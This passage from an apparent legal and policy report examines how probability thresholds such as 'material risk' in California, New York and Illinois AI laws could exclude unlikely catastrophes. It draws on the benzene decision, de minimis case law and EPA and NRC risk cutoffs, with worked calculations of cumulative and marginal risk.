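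Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) applies this line of thought to AI. Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an extreme event that nothing in the past pointed to and that people find easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. AI companies have little reason to correct this mistake, since they would bear only a fraction of the losses from a disaster.

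Some of Kolt's criticism is out of date because it concerned a draft of the EU's AI Act that placed only light duties on general-purpose models. The final Act includes the rules on systemic risk described above. Kolt, Posner and Wiener also wrote about the neglect of unlikely catastrophes in general, not about two-part legal tests. But their work helps explain how people in companies and agencies could use such a test to exclude more risks than its drafters intended.

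### Harms without precedent

People often judge how likely something is by counting past cases, and a disaster that has never happened has none. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, another review of Posner's book, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that people can imagine many of these catastrophes because films have made them vivid. In Posner's view, people struggle to take an event seriously when they have no historical record to estimate its frequency from. A developer could picture an engineered pandemic in detail and still not regard it as "foreseeable" in the sense of something to plan for.

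Posner himself too easily dismissed the danger of superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advance. Two decades later, three state legislatures have listed loss of control over AI among the catastrophes that developers must consider.

*The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) named this kind of neglect. In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, but they can see the catch shrink and learn to restrain themselves. A rare catastrophe may give no warning. In a lecture that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) summarizes under the same title, Wiener traced the neglect to both psychology and politics. People underrate events they cannot recall and grow numb when the number of victims is very large. The threat of punishment also deters too little if the disaster could bankrupt the culprit or destroy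 the courts. Wiener's main argument for acting early is that societies cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster they may not survive.

The state AI laws reduce this problem by naming the broad dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the particular route to a disaster may still surprise everyone. Kolt describes researchers who used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic substances instead. It produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons in under six hours, and one of the researchers said the worrying part was how easy it had been. Developers observe only the capabilities they test for, so a company that does little testing will foresee few of the dangers.

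*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A court would normally ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so a company could not rely on its own ignorance. But if the whole industry does little to look for possible misuses, a court may consider that level of care reasonable.

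### Several conditions at once

Under the three state laws, a risk has to meet six conditions to count as catastrophic. Suppose each condition lets through 90 percent of the disasters legislators would want to cover, and failing one condition doesn't change a disaster's chance of failing another. All six would then let through only 53 percent. If each let through 80 percent, all six would let through 26 percent.

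The conditions in actual laws overlap, so the loss would probably be smaller. A scenario that seems unforeseeable will usually seem immaterial too, and it can only be excluded once. Counting conditions is also a crude way to compare laws, since New York's abandoned "probable consequence" test alone could have excluded more misuse than several mild conditions together.

The bigger effect may be on disputes between companies and regulators. A company can keep a danger outside the law by winning on any one of the six points, while the regulator has to win on all of them. This matters most for improbable disasters, because there is little direct evidence about any of the points.

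### Small risks that add up

The flood risk in New Orleans was small in any one year but large over decades. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) reports that the US Army Corps of Engineers had put the chance of a flood like the one in 2005 at 0.33 percent a year. Over thirty years, that is almost 10 percent. A law that covered only risks of at least 1 percent a year would not have applied to it.

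With AI, risk can accumulate across models as well as across years. Suppose that companies release 20 frontier models a year, that each stays in use for a year until a successor replaces it, and that each has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. If the law sets a floor of 1 percent and applies it to each model separately, no model has a risk that counts. The chance of at least one catastrophe is nevertheless:

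1 − (1 − 0.002)^20 ≈ 3.9% in one year

1 − (1 − 0.002)^200 ≈ 33% in ten years

To keep the total below 1 percent a year, the limit for each of the 20 models would have to be about 0.05 percent, or about 0.01 percent if there were 100 models. No fixed limit per model can cap the total risk if the number of models keeps growing.

These figures assume that the models' failures are independent of each other, which is doubtful. Developers use similar methods and data, so a flaw in one model may exist in many. The results under other assumptions differ a great deal, even though each model's own risk is still 0.2 percent:

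| Assumption | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 3.9% | 33% |
| No two failures ever happen together | 4% | 40% |
| All of a year's models fail together or not at all, and each year is independent | 0.2% | 2% |
| There is a 10% chance that every model carries a 2% risk, and a 90% chance that none carries any | 3.3% | 9.8% |

The last row is perhaps the most realistic, because experts disagree about whether the models are dangerous at all. In that row, five years without a catastrophe would lower the chance that the models are dangerous from 10 percent to about 1.5 percent. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.04 a year in all four rows, so an expected-harm test gives the same result in each if every catastrophe does equal damage. But the result of a test based on the chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how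 the failures are related.

All the ten-year figures also assume that nothing changes during the decade. Better safeguards would lower them, more capable models could raise them, and governments would surely respond to a first catastrophe.

A 33 percent risk does not justify far more spending than a 3.9 percent one, because ten years of AI precautions cost about ten times as much as one year. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) makes a similar point about tsunamis, arguing that governments have to compare the yearly cost of protection with the yearly expected loss, not the total loss. By this standard, warning sirens are worth their cost, but moving everyone away from the coast mostly isn't. The AI example supports a narrower criticism, that the same overall danger can fall inside or outside the law depending on whether someone assesses the models one at a time or together.

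A regulator who added up the risk estimates for every model would still miss some dangers. Kolt argues that black swans arise from the interaction of complex systems and not from a single piece of technology. In 2010, automated trading programs set off a trillion-dollar stock market crash. Separate safety assessments of each program might have found almost no risk, and their sum would also have been too low.

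### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Developers sometimes assess "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what exists without it. The company framework quoted at the start of this report does this when it excludes outcomes people could bring about in the same way with existing tools. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding one more model protects nobody if a terrorist can get equally good help elsewhere.

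A risk threshold can miss a large cumulative increase if its baseline includes earlier AI models. Suppose that the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 0.1 percent a year without AI, and that each new generation of models adds 0.2 percentage points. After ten generations the chance is 2.1 percent, 21 times the original figure. Yet each developer could truthfully report an increase of only 0.2 points over the models already available, which is below a floor of 1 point. The increase over the risk without AI would have reached that floor with the fifth generation.

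Two competitors can produce the same result without any change over time. If both release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can argue that without its own model, attackers would use the other's. Each model's marginal risk is then close to zero, even though the two models together account for all of the added danger. The same problem arises in tort cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

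The state laws close part of this loophole, because information that people can get only from another foundation model doesn't count as public. A developer can't excuse its model's advice on making weapons by saying that a rival chatbot gives the same advice. The rule helps less with harms that don't depend on information, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out itself. A developer could still argue that its contribution to such a harm was immaterial because other models would have done the same. Whether a contribution counts as material depends largely on the baseline that each company chooses for its safety plan.

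A fixed baseline can also attribute an existing danger to a new model, even though nobody can now remove that danger. A developer could avoid both errors by reporting two numbers. The increase in risk over today's models is relevant to whether to release the new model, and the increase over a world without such models is relevant to whether the whole class needs regulation.

### Replies to the critics

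Defenders of these thresholds can point out that a law's definition of risk need not decide which companies the law covers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the experts whom Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047 note that policymakers often set a law's scope by computing cost or number of users. They call such thresholds imperfect but necessary. California followed this approach, which answers the objection that companies go unregulated when the catastrophes they might cause are unlikely. But a company covered by the law can still say very little about a danger that it considers immaterial.

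Another reply is that **courts and agencies can read the floor as very low**. The California report offers some support for this. Bommasani and colleagues write that experts disagree about the probability of severe and possibly irreversible harms, but they still want the state to prepare for them. They accept simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. They also say they aim to reduce "material risks", so they evidently did not use "material" to exclude dangers of disputed probability. A court does not have to follow an advisory report, but this one makes a high floor harder to defend. The floor would still have to be very low to cover risks that add up across models, since each of the 20 models in the example has a risk of only 0.2 percent.

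The best reply to this criticism is that companies may have to assess a danger before anyone knows its probability. The EU's Code of Practice requires this for its four specified risks, and the state laws arguably require at least a preliminary assessment. Critics can then object only that the first assessment may not be thorough enough. That objection is important, but it is much less damaging than the claim that the law ignores unlikely catastrophes.

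Defenders can also say that regulators have limited attention. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues count setting priorities and helping to distribute resources for supervision among the strengths of risk-based rules. Wiener, reviewing Posner, raises a harder version of the problem, which is that the number of imaginable disasters approaches infinity as the lowest probability someone is willing to consider approaches zero. Precautions can also cause disasters. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes overstate rare risks that they dread and neglect routine ones.

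This reply shows that a law needs some kind of filter, but it need not be a probability floor. A regulator can also limit the work by listing a few severe dangers, which requires no probability estimates. However, such a list omits any danger its drafters failed to imagine. The Institute for Law & AI has published a proposal for a US executive order that would help fill this gap by requiring federal agencies to report on relevant catastrophic and existential risks and suggest action. Agencies could use these reports to find new entries for the list, whatever threshold applied to companies.

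### Exclusion by the text and exclusion in practice

The state laws can be read to exclude unlikely catastrophes, but they do not have to be read that way, because "material" could mean almost any probability. The laws also do not require anyone to add up the risks of different companies' models.

There is better evidence that unlikely catastrophes are left out in practice, but it points to general neglect rather than to the thresholds. Posner complained in 2004 that the law was contributing little to the subject of his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*. He blamed psychology and politics rather than statutory probability floors, and those causes would remain even if legislators deleted the word "material". Similarly, the finding that most organizations don't systematically list misuse scenarios describes a failure to look for risks, not a decision that the risks were too small.

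Unlikely catastrophes are not always neglected. Astronomers searched for large asteroids because someone was given responsibility for that work. By 2006, according to Parson, they had catalogued 159 of an estimated 200 to 250 asteroids that were at least a kilometer wide and could pass close to the Earth. The yearly chance of a strike by an object that size is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

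There has been little time to observe the thresholds' effects in AI, because California's law has applied for less than a year and the other two are not yet in force. Published safety plans will show which dangers companies chose to assess, but are less likely to show which ones they dismissed at the start as too improbable, unless regulators ask for a list of rejected scenarios and the probability assigned to each.

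## The case for proving a significant risk first: the benzene decision

Since 1980, the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had to show that a risk is significant before setting a permanent standard against it. The requirement comes from *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, in which the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene. The test is conjunctive because the risk must be a "significant risk" and the harm must be a "material health impairment". The minimum severity is low. Congress added the word "material" after a senator asked whether employers would have to protect their workers from mosquitoes. Leukemia, the disease in the benzene case, easily exceeds that minimum, so the dispute was about probability.

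### The benzene limit

Manufacturers use benzene to make fuels, solvents and pesticides, and people who breathe a lot of it for years can develop leukemia. From 1971 OSHA allowed an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. In February 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm.

Nearly all the evidence came from much higher exposures. Turkish shoemakers who developed leukemia had worked in air with 150 to 650 ppm. A study of two Ohio plants found seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers, when 1.4 were expected. The study's first report gave exposures as no more than 15 ppm, but surveys at one plant had found well over 100 ppm. Only a study by Dow Chemical pointed to leukemia below 10 ppm, with three deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals.

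Better data were hard to get because leukemia can take more than twenty years to appear, and few employers had measured benzene levels that long ago. So scientists had to estimate the risk at low doses from what they knew about high ones. *OSHA at the Threshold* (1981), a law review comment that defends the agency, explains that the available statistical methods gave vastly different estimates.

OSHA avoided the problem with a general policy on carcinogens. Once it had established that a substance causes cancer at some dose, it presumed that every dose carries some risk. Unless industry could prove that a safe level exists, OSHA set the lowest limit that was technically achievable and that the industry as a whole could afford. The size of the risk at 10 ppm therefore did not affect the limit. When OSHA proposed the new limit, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level,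 but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

An industry witness estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the figure and added that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit in any case. OSHA calculated that the rule would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers. It would cost $266 million in equipment, up to $205 million to operate in the first year, and about $34 million a year after that.

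### Why "safe" did not mean "risk-free"

No opinion in the case had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart joined in full and Justice Lewis Powell joined in most parts. Justice William Rehnquist agreed only with the result, and Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented with three others. Four justices therefore supported the significant-risk requirement. Powell did not join the part containing the best-known passages, on numbers and the burden of proof, so only three justices supported those.

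The case concerned two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. One defines a standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The other, on toxic materials, requires OSHA to set the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health. OSHA relied on the second provision, but Stevens began with the first. He reasoned that a measure can't be necessary to make a workplace safe unless the workplace is unsafe, and that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that a new limit would reduce it.

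Stevens also worried that OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit if proof that a substance caused cancer at any dose justified the strictest affordable limit. The government's research institute for workplace health had listed 2,415 suspected carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively concluded that 269 of them were proven. A law that gave an agency so much power might be unconstitutional, so Stevens preferred a narrower reading. He pointed out that OSHA had not applied its own reasoning consistently. It had exempted workplaces below 0.5 ppm from monitoring and medical examinations, largely because the benefits were too small to justify the cost.

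This argument is stronger as policy than as a reading of the text. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Is OSHA Unconstitutional?* (2008) that the plurality failed to deal with the words "no employee will suffer", since even a risk of one in two million could kill a few people in a large workforce. In his view, the plurality really relied on a background principle that when a safety law is unclear, courts should not read it to allow heavy burdens for trivial gains.

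### Two numbers and a burden of proof

Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor with 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant. He did not say where between these figures the line falls.

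The two examples differ less than they appear to, because the water risk is for a single drink and the gasoline risk is for regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks a day for 70 years takes nearly 128,000 of them. At one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 7,800, only eight times smaller than the gasoline risk. If 200 million people each had five drinks a day, the plurality's example of a clearly insignificant risk would cause about 365 deaths a year. The chance of harm from an AI system likewise depends on whether someone counts a single exchange or all of them.

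The plurality also required OSHA to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presents a significant risk. This standard of proof is separate from how large a risk must be to count as significant. If a risk of one in a thousand is significant, OSHA has to show that the risk is probably at least that high, not that any worker will probably get leukemia. Stevens noted that Congress can place the burden on industry instead, as it did by requiring pesticide manufacturers to establish that their products are still safe.

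Several concessions make the rule less strict than it sounds:

- The requirement is "not a mathematical straitjacket", and OSHA has no duty to calculate an exact probability.
- OSHA needs nothing close to scientific certainty.
- It may use cautious assumptions that risk too much protection rather than too little, if a body of reputable scientific thought supports them.
- Whether a risk of a given size counts as "significant" is largely a question of policy.

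The last concession matters most for unlikely catastrophes. The opinion does not stop an agency from treating a smaller probability as significant when the harm is much greater, which a federal appeals court had already allowed in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

The permission to use cautious assumptions is hard to reconcile with the burden of proof. In the earlier example of two theories about scenario C, the theory that the risk is zero was probably right, so a regulator could not show that a significant risk is more likely than not. But if reputable scientists hold the other theory, which puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000, the regulator could arguably adopt it as a cautious assumption and meet the burden. The plurality did not explain whether the permission or the burden should prevail.

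### Powell on cost and Rehnquist on delegation

Powell thought OSHA had at least tried to prove a significant risk. He agreed that it had failed, but called the case close. Where no known method could produce a reasonable numerical estimate, he thought expert opinion could be enough.

Powell objected mainly to the cost. In his view, a standard is not "reasonably necessary" if the expense is "wholly disproportionate" to the expected benefits. Money that an industry spends on a speculative danger also cannot be spent on more serious ones. The benzene rule would have cost $1,390 per protected worker in rubber manufacturing but $82,000 in the refinery units that produced benzene. Marshall called such figures misleading, because most of the costs would be one-time while the equipment would go on protecting future employees.

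The Court rejected Powell's view in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). It held that OSHA does not have to balance costs against benefits when it regulates toxic materials, because "feasible" means capable of being done. OSHA must still find a significant risk first, but it may then require precautions whose costs exceed their benefits.

Rehnquist thought the justices were arguing over a question Congress should have settled: whether to weigh workers' lives against industry's resources or to put lives ahead of nearly everything else. Instead, Congress wrote "to the extent feasible", which Rehnquist called a "legislative mirage" because each member of Congress could see in it whatever he liked. He would have struck down the provision as it applied to substances with no known or achievable safe level, because he thought Congress may not hand such a choice to an official.

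The federal constitutional rule he relied on doesn't bind state legislatures, but his complaint applies to much of the wording of AI laws. A legislature that writes "material risk" without defining it also leaves someone else to decide how likely a mass killing must be before the law applies. The plurality read the word "significant" into the statute, which mostly returned the same choice to the agency.

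### Marshall's dissent

Marshall accused the plurality of replacing Congress's policy with its own. OSHA had heard 95 witnesses and gathered more than 50 volumes of evidence. It had found that the new limit would save lives, though it could not say how many. Marshall thought this was all the Act required, since Congress knew it was asking the agency to regulate under uncertainty.

Marshall argued that if a court demanded realistic figures, OSHA would either be paralyzed or have to "deceive the public" with calculations based on arbitrary assumptions. Meanwhile, workers would bear the consequences of the uncertainty. He used the industry estimate to show how weak such calculations were. The witness who made it had assumed, for example, that the risk fell in proportion to the dose, and that the quarter of the Ohio workers whom researchers couldn't trace were alive and would never get leukemia.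 The witness had admitted that the data were "lousy" and that the result was "slightly better than a guess".

The companies argued that the benzene risk was too low to meet the Act's "material" requirement. Marshall replied in a footnote to his dissent that the word describes the impairment, not the risk of impairment. If OSHA could act only against a material risk, it could not regulate a substance that poses a small danger to each worker but kills many people in a large workforce. In the California, New York and Illinois AI laws, "material" describes the risk, so Marshall's argument can't be used to avoid a probability floor there.

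Marshall also found some encouragement in the other opinions. Powell and the four dissenters agreed that OSHA may regulate a risk even when the best available evidence is not enough to quantify it. Five of the nine justices therefore rejected a universal rule that regulators must put a number on a risk, although people often cite the benzene case for that rule.

### One in a thousand

OSHA later adopted the gasoline example as its benchmark, treating a risk as significant if it would kill at least 1 in 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life. Sunstein (2024), in *It All Started with Benzene*, writes that the Department of Labor still uses the figure. But Stevens had offered 1 in 1,000 only as a risk that a reasonable person might consider significant, and he did not say that 1 in 2,000 would be too small.

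The difference could have mattered in the benzene case. Two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers is a risk of about 1 in 2,000 over 45 years, or half the benchmark. That is an average over workers who mostly breathed far less than 10 ppm, so even on the industry's estimate, the risk to someone who worked at the legal limit would have been higher.

OSHA took seven years to issue a new standard. In February 1986, with benzene still in court, the D.C. Circuit's *In re United Steelworkers of America* (1986) began by calling it "undisputed" that the substance poses significant health risks. The 1987 standard again set the limit at 1 ppm. This time OSHA estimated that 45 years of exposure at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that exposure at 1 ppm would cause about 10. The old limit had allowed a risk nearly a hundred times the benchmark, and the new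 one still allowed ten times. OSHA may act only if a risk is significant, and feasibility then limits how far it can reduce that risk.

This history gives both sides some support. OSHA first tried to lower the limit to 1 ppm in May 1977, with an emergency rule that an appeals court blocked. For the next ten years, the law allowed exposures that OSHA later found extremely dangerous, and the final limit was still 1 ppm. The government had warned in its brief to the Court, which *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances* describes, that a duty to wait for more evidence would let the regulated companies control the timing. But the requirement to prove a significant risk can't explain the whole delay. The plurality had said that existing studies would help to show whether the risk was significant, so OSHA could probably have attempted a calculation much sooner.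 The 1987 rule also rested on an estimate that outsiders could examine.

### What a finding of significant risk is good for

Defenders of the decision argue that regulators make better choices when they have to estimate a risk. Sunstein says the case has had "an important and salutary effect" because it guards against imposing high costs for small benefits.

An estimate of risk lets an agency distinguish between hazards that a policy based only on whether a substance causes cancer would treat alike. When OSHA regulated the fumes from coke ovens in the 1970s, it calculated that they caused more than 200 extra deaths a year among 21,000 workers. That made each worker's yearly risk about 850 times the industry's figure for benzene. A White House council made a much lower estimate, of 8 to 35 lives saved a year among 14,000 workers, but even 8 would mean a risk 50 times the benzene figure.

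Estimates can also be checked. Marshall could criticize the industry's calculation in detail because the witness had stated the assumptions behind it. OSHA's claim that the benefits of the new limit "may be appreciable" gave critics much less to test. A bad estimate may therefore be more useful than a vague statement, as long as nobody treats it as more reliable than it is.

A defender of the significant-risk requirement could add that almost any powerful general-purpose AI model could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. A regulator who had to show only that much could restrict all of them, just as OSHA's policy could have reached thousands of chemicals. A regulator who had to show a significant risk would need to explain which model is dangerous, how it could cause harm and roughly how likely that harm is. This is a strong argument against rules that impose large costs merely because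 harm is possible.

This argument gives weaker support to a fixed probability floor, because the defenders object to costs that are out of proportion to benefits, and preventing a small chance of an enormous loss can have a large expected benefit. Sunstein (2001) describes in *Cost-Benefit Default Principles* how courts let agencies exempt trivial risks when a statute is unclear. But he argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that spending money to prevent a complete disaster makes sense even if its probability is relatively low. On his account of the benzene case, the proper test is closer to expected harm than to a conjunctive threshold.

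### How far the decision carries over to AI

Benzene had already killed people when OSHA tried to regulate it. Researchers knew roughly how much benzene some of the victims had breathed, and could debate how to extrapolate to lower doses. No comparable record exists for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. Experiments can measure what a model can do, but they don't produce a death rate from which to extrapolate. A strict demand for numbers would therefore be harder to meet for AI than for benzene, even if AI were more dangerous. Powell's view that expert opinion can be enough would be more workable.

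The plurality also assumed that regulators could correct their mistakes. If OSHA set a limit too high, medical tests would reveal the error, and employers could move susceptible workers before they suffered permanent damage. If regulators learned that they had underestimated a risk only after a pandemic killed 100 million people, they could not undo the deaths.

However, the same passage supports some of the duties in AI laws. Stevens wrote that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below a properly set limit, to check the assumptions behind that limit. Safety assessments and incident reports serve a similar purpose, because they produce the information needed for a finding of significant risk. So someone who accepts the benzene decision can still demand less proof for a duty to investigate than for a ban. The three state laws consist mostly of duties to assess, publish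 and report.

#### One worker and eight billion people

The justices considered a risk that falls on workers one at a time. If ten thousand workers each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, about ten will die, spread over decades. None of the opinions dealt with a danger that will probably kill nobody but might kill millions at once.

Whether such a danger exceeds OSHA's benchmark of one in a thousand depends on whether the benchmark is applied to the chance of the event or to each person's risk of dying in it. Scenario C in the first section was a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100 million deaths. The chance that it happens at least once in 45 years is about 1 in 220, well above the benchmark. But if the victims are spread at random among 8 billion people, each person's risk of dying in it over 45 years is about 1 in 18,000, well below the benchmark. Stevens's gasoline example concerned the risk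 to a person, so the second calculation is closer to his example.

The table shows how likely an event would have to be for each person's risk to reach 1 in 1,000 over 45 years, again assuming the victims are spread at random across the world.

| Deaths in one event | Yearly probability needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | Impossible with one event a year; it would take about 3,600 |
| 100 million | About 1 in 560 |
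| 8 billion | About 1 in 45,000 |

Used in this way, the benchmark is an extremely permissive sliding scale. Any risk expected to cause fewer than about 178,000 deaths a year worldwide would fall below it. OSHA never intended the figure for this purpose, and a legislature that borrowed "one in a thousand" for AI would have to specify whether it meant the chance of the disaster or the chance that a particular person dies in it.

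#### One statute among many

The decision interpreted a single federal law, mainly the words "reasonably necessary or appropriate" and "safe". It does not determine how a state court should interpret "material" in an AI law. It also does not prevent a legislature from choosing a lower probability, dropping the probability requirement or making companies prove that their products are safe. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois imposed the main duties themselves, so those duties apply without an agency first having to find a significant risk.

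The case would matter more if a federal agency tried to restrict AI models under an older, broadly worded statute. Sunstein regards the case as the first modern appearance of the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Leske (2026), a critic of the doctrine, also counts it among the doctrine's roots. *The New Nondelegation*, an essay that defends the doctrine, places the benzene statute among the broadly worded laws whose limits courts have had to work out. An agency that relied on such a law to address an unlikely catastrophe would have to persuade a court that Congress meant to give it that power. Legislators could avoid much of this dispute by writing into the law that a very severe harm can justify regulation even when its probability is low.

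## The case for ignoring very small risks

The old legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex* means that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Applied to safety rules, it would restrict regulators less than the benzene plurality did. Regulators may pursue most risks but should ignore those too small to matter, because almost everything people make carries some danger, and trying to eliminate the last of it uses up money and attention. A floor defended this way would exclude far fewer risks than the 1 percent floor in the earlier examples.

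### Trifles in court

Much of the modern doctrine comes from Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the court considered an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exemption that let plants emitting less than 50 tons of a pollutant a year skip the main parts of the Clean Air Act's review before construction. EPA expected about 2,400 applications from such plants and thought reviewing them would cost more than the small cut in pollution was worth.

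The court rejected the exemption. But Leventhal added that agencies usually have an implied power to make exceptions when regulation would "yield a gain of trivial or no value". The D.C. Circuit later quoted these words in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). An agency that uses this power has to show that the gain is trivial. It can't use the power merely because a rule's costs exceed its benefits, which was roughly EPA's argument.

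The burden of proof is therefore the reverse of the one in the benzene case. If nobody can tell how large a risk is, OSHA can't regulate it, but the risk doesn't qualify for an exemption under the de minimis doctrine either. Because the probabilities are so uncertain for AI, where the burden of proof falls may matter more than the threshold a legislature picks.

In *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ban on plastic drinks bottles that could leak traces of acrylonitrile, a chemical that had harmed laboratory animals. The FDA's commissioner had written that a substance is a food additive if any amount of it migrates into food. That would cover every container, because any two substances in contact exchange some molecules. Judge Leventhal held that Congress could not have meant this. The FDA had to find, with a fair degree of confidence,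 that more than an insignificant amount gets into the food. It could exempt negligible amounts if it gave its reasons, but it was not required to. The court sent the case back to the FDA, partly because new tests, a hundred times more sensitive, might show that the chemical did not migrate from bottles that contained very little of it.

Congress can also rule out such exceptions. The Delaney Clause forbade the FDA to approve any color additive "found ... to induce cancer in man or animal". *Public Citizen* concerned two cosmetic dyes that the FDA had approved even though they caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19 and 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17, and the FDA regarded any risk below one in a million as negligible.

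The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, and so does spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger, instead of in Washington. A person would have to use more than 2,000 chemicals at that level of risk to run a hundredth of the average male smoker's risk. The judges still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because the clause's wording was rigid. They thought Congress might have had understandable reasons for an absolute rule: the public was alarmed about cancer, legislators saw little value in brighter lipstick, and they could change the law if it turned out badly.

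The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the ban could make people less safe, since a manufacturer might replace a dye that has a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer with one that has a 1 in 10 million risk of poisoning. That is probably the best argument for a de minimis exception. The more familiar argument, that an exception saves effort, did not apply because the FDA knew the dyes were nearly harmless only after scientists had tested them on animals and calculated the risk to people. A developer that calls an AI danger immaterial before doing any comparable work saves effort but doesn't know that the danger is small.

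In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit reached the same result for food. EPA had let farmers keep using four cancer-causing pesticides because it considered the risk from residues in processed food negligible. The court set the decision aside because a nearly identical Delaney Clause barred food additives that cause cancer, whatever the degree of risk. EPA objected that the rule made little sense, since it could ban one pesticide and permit a more dangerous one that happened not to concentrate during processing. The judges replied that only Congress could change the rule, which it did in 1996 by exempting pesticide residues from the clause (Cross 1997, *The Consequences of Consensus*).

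These cases concern federal agencies, but they suggest how an American court might read an AI statute without a probability floor. If a legislature deleted "material" from its definition of catastrophic risk, companies would not necessarily have to study absurd scenarios, because a court could still infer an exception for trivial risks. Defenders of a floor therefore have less need to write one into the law than they may think.

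### The cutoffs agencies chose

In its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), which again dealt with benzene, EPA presumed that a risk was acceptable if the most exposed person living near a plant had no more than about a 1 in 10,000 lifetime chance of getting cancer from its emissions. It then tried to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account. Both figures assume that someone breathes the polluted air all day for 70 years. Spread evenly over those years, a risk of 1 in a million is about 1 in 70 million a year.

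EPA called the first of the two numbers a benchmark and not "a rigid line", though people often quote both as if they were fixed limits. It had considered three simpler rules, each with a single number, and rejected them all because no single measure captured everything that mattered. It warned that a risk could be unacceptable if enough people were exposed, even if each person's risk was low.

One of EPA's decisions is an example of a well-founded exemption. Chemical plants that made ethylbenzene and styrene gave their most exposed neighbors a lifetime cancer risk of 2 in 100,000, which is 20 times the one-in-a-million goal. But so few people lived close by that EPA expected only one case nationwide every 300 years. EPA required no further controls, which would have cost about $200,000 a year, or $60 million per case even if they had prevented every case.

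In July 1990, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a more ambitious policy. Its "below regulatory concern" policy set out when it would stop regulating slightly radioactive materials, such as some waste and consumer products. It required both that the average dose to the most exposed group be below 10 millirem a year (1 millirem for products in widespread use) and that the total dose to everyone be below 1,000 person-rem a year. By the NRC's own conversion factor, a lifetime at 10 millirem a year carries about a 3.5 in 10,000 risk of fatal cancer, which is 350 times the one-in-a-million line that the FDA and EPA used. The limit on the total dose corresponds to one death every two years.

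NRC anticipated several problems with a cutoff. It promised to define each activity broadly, so that nobody could get an exemption by splitting an activity into small parts or diluting the material. It would also consider the combined dose from several exempt activities, as well as possible accidents and misuse. But it let applicants leave any dose below 0.1 millirem a year out of the total, because adding up such small doses was complicated and gave a false sense of precision. If an exempt product gave slightly less than that to each of 330 million people, the official total dose would be zero, although the same conversion factor implies about 16 deaths a year.

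The public objected, and the policy never took full effect. According to an NRC press release (NRC, 1993), the agency suspended the policy in 1991 and tried to negotiate a consensus, but could not get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked the policy in 1992 but left NRC free to grant exemptions one at a time, so Congress evidently objected to a general cutoff rather than to every exemption.

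### One in a million for each person, or for everyone at once

Suppose each of the roughly 330 million people in the United States has a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year from some cause. The cause might be a pollutant that kills people independently of one another, or a single event that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would kill everybody. Either way, multiplying the personal risk by the population gives 330 expected deaths.

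| | Independent deaths | One shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected deaths | 330 | 330 |
| Deaths in a typical year | 294 to 366 | 0 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Standard deviation of deaths | 18 | 330,000 |
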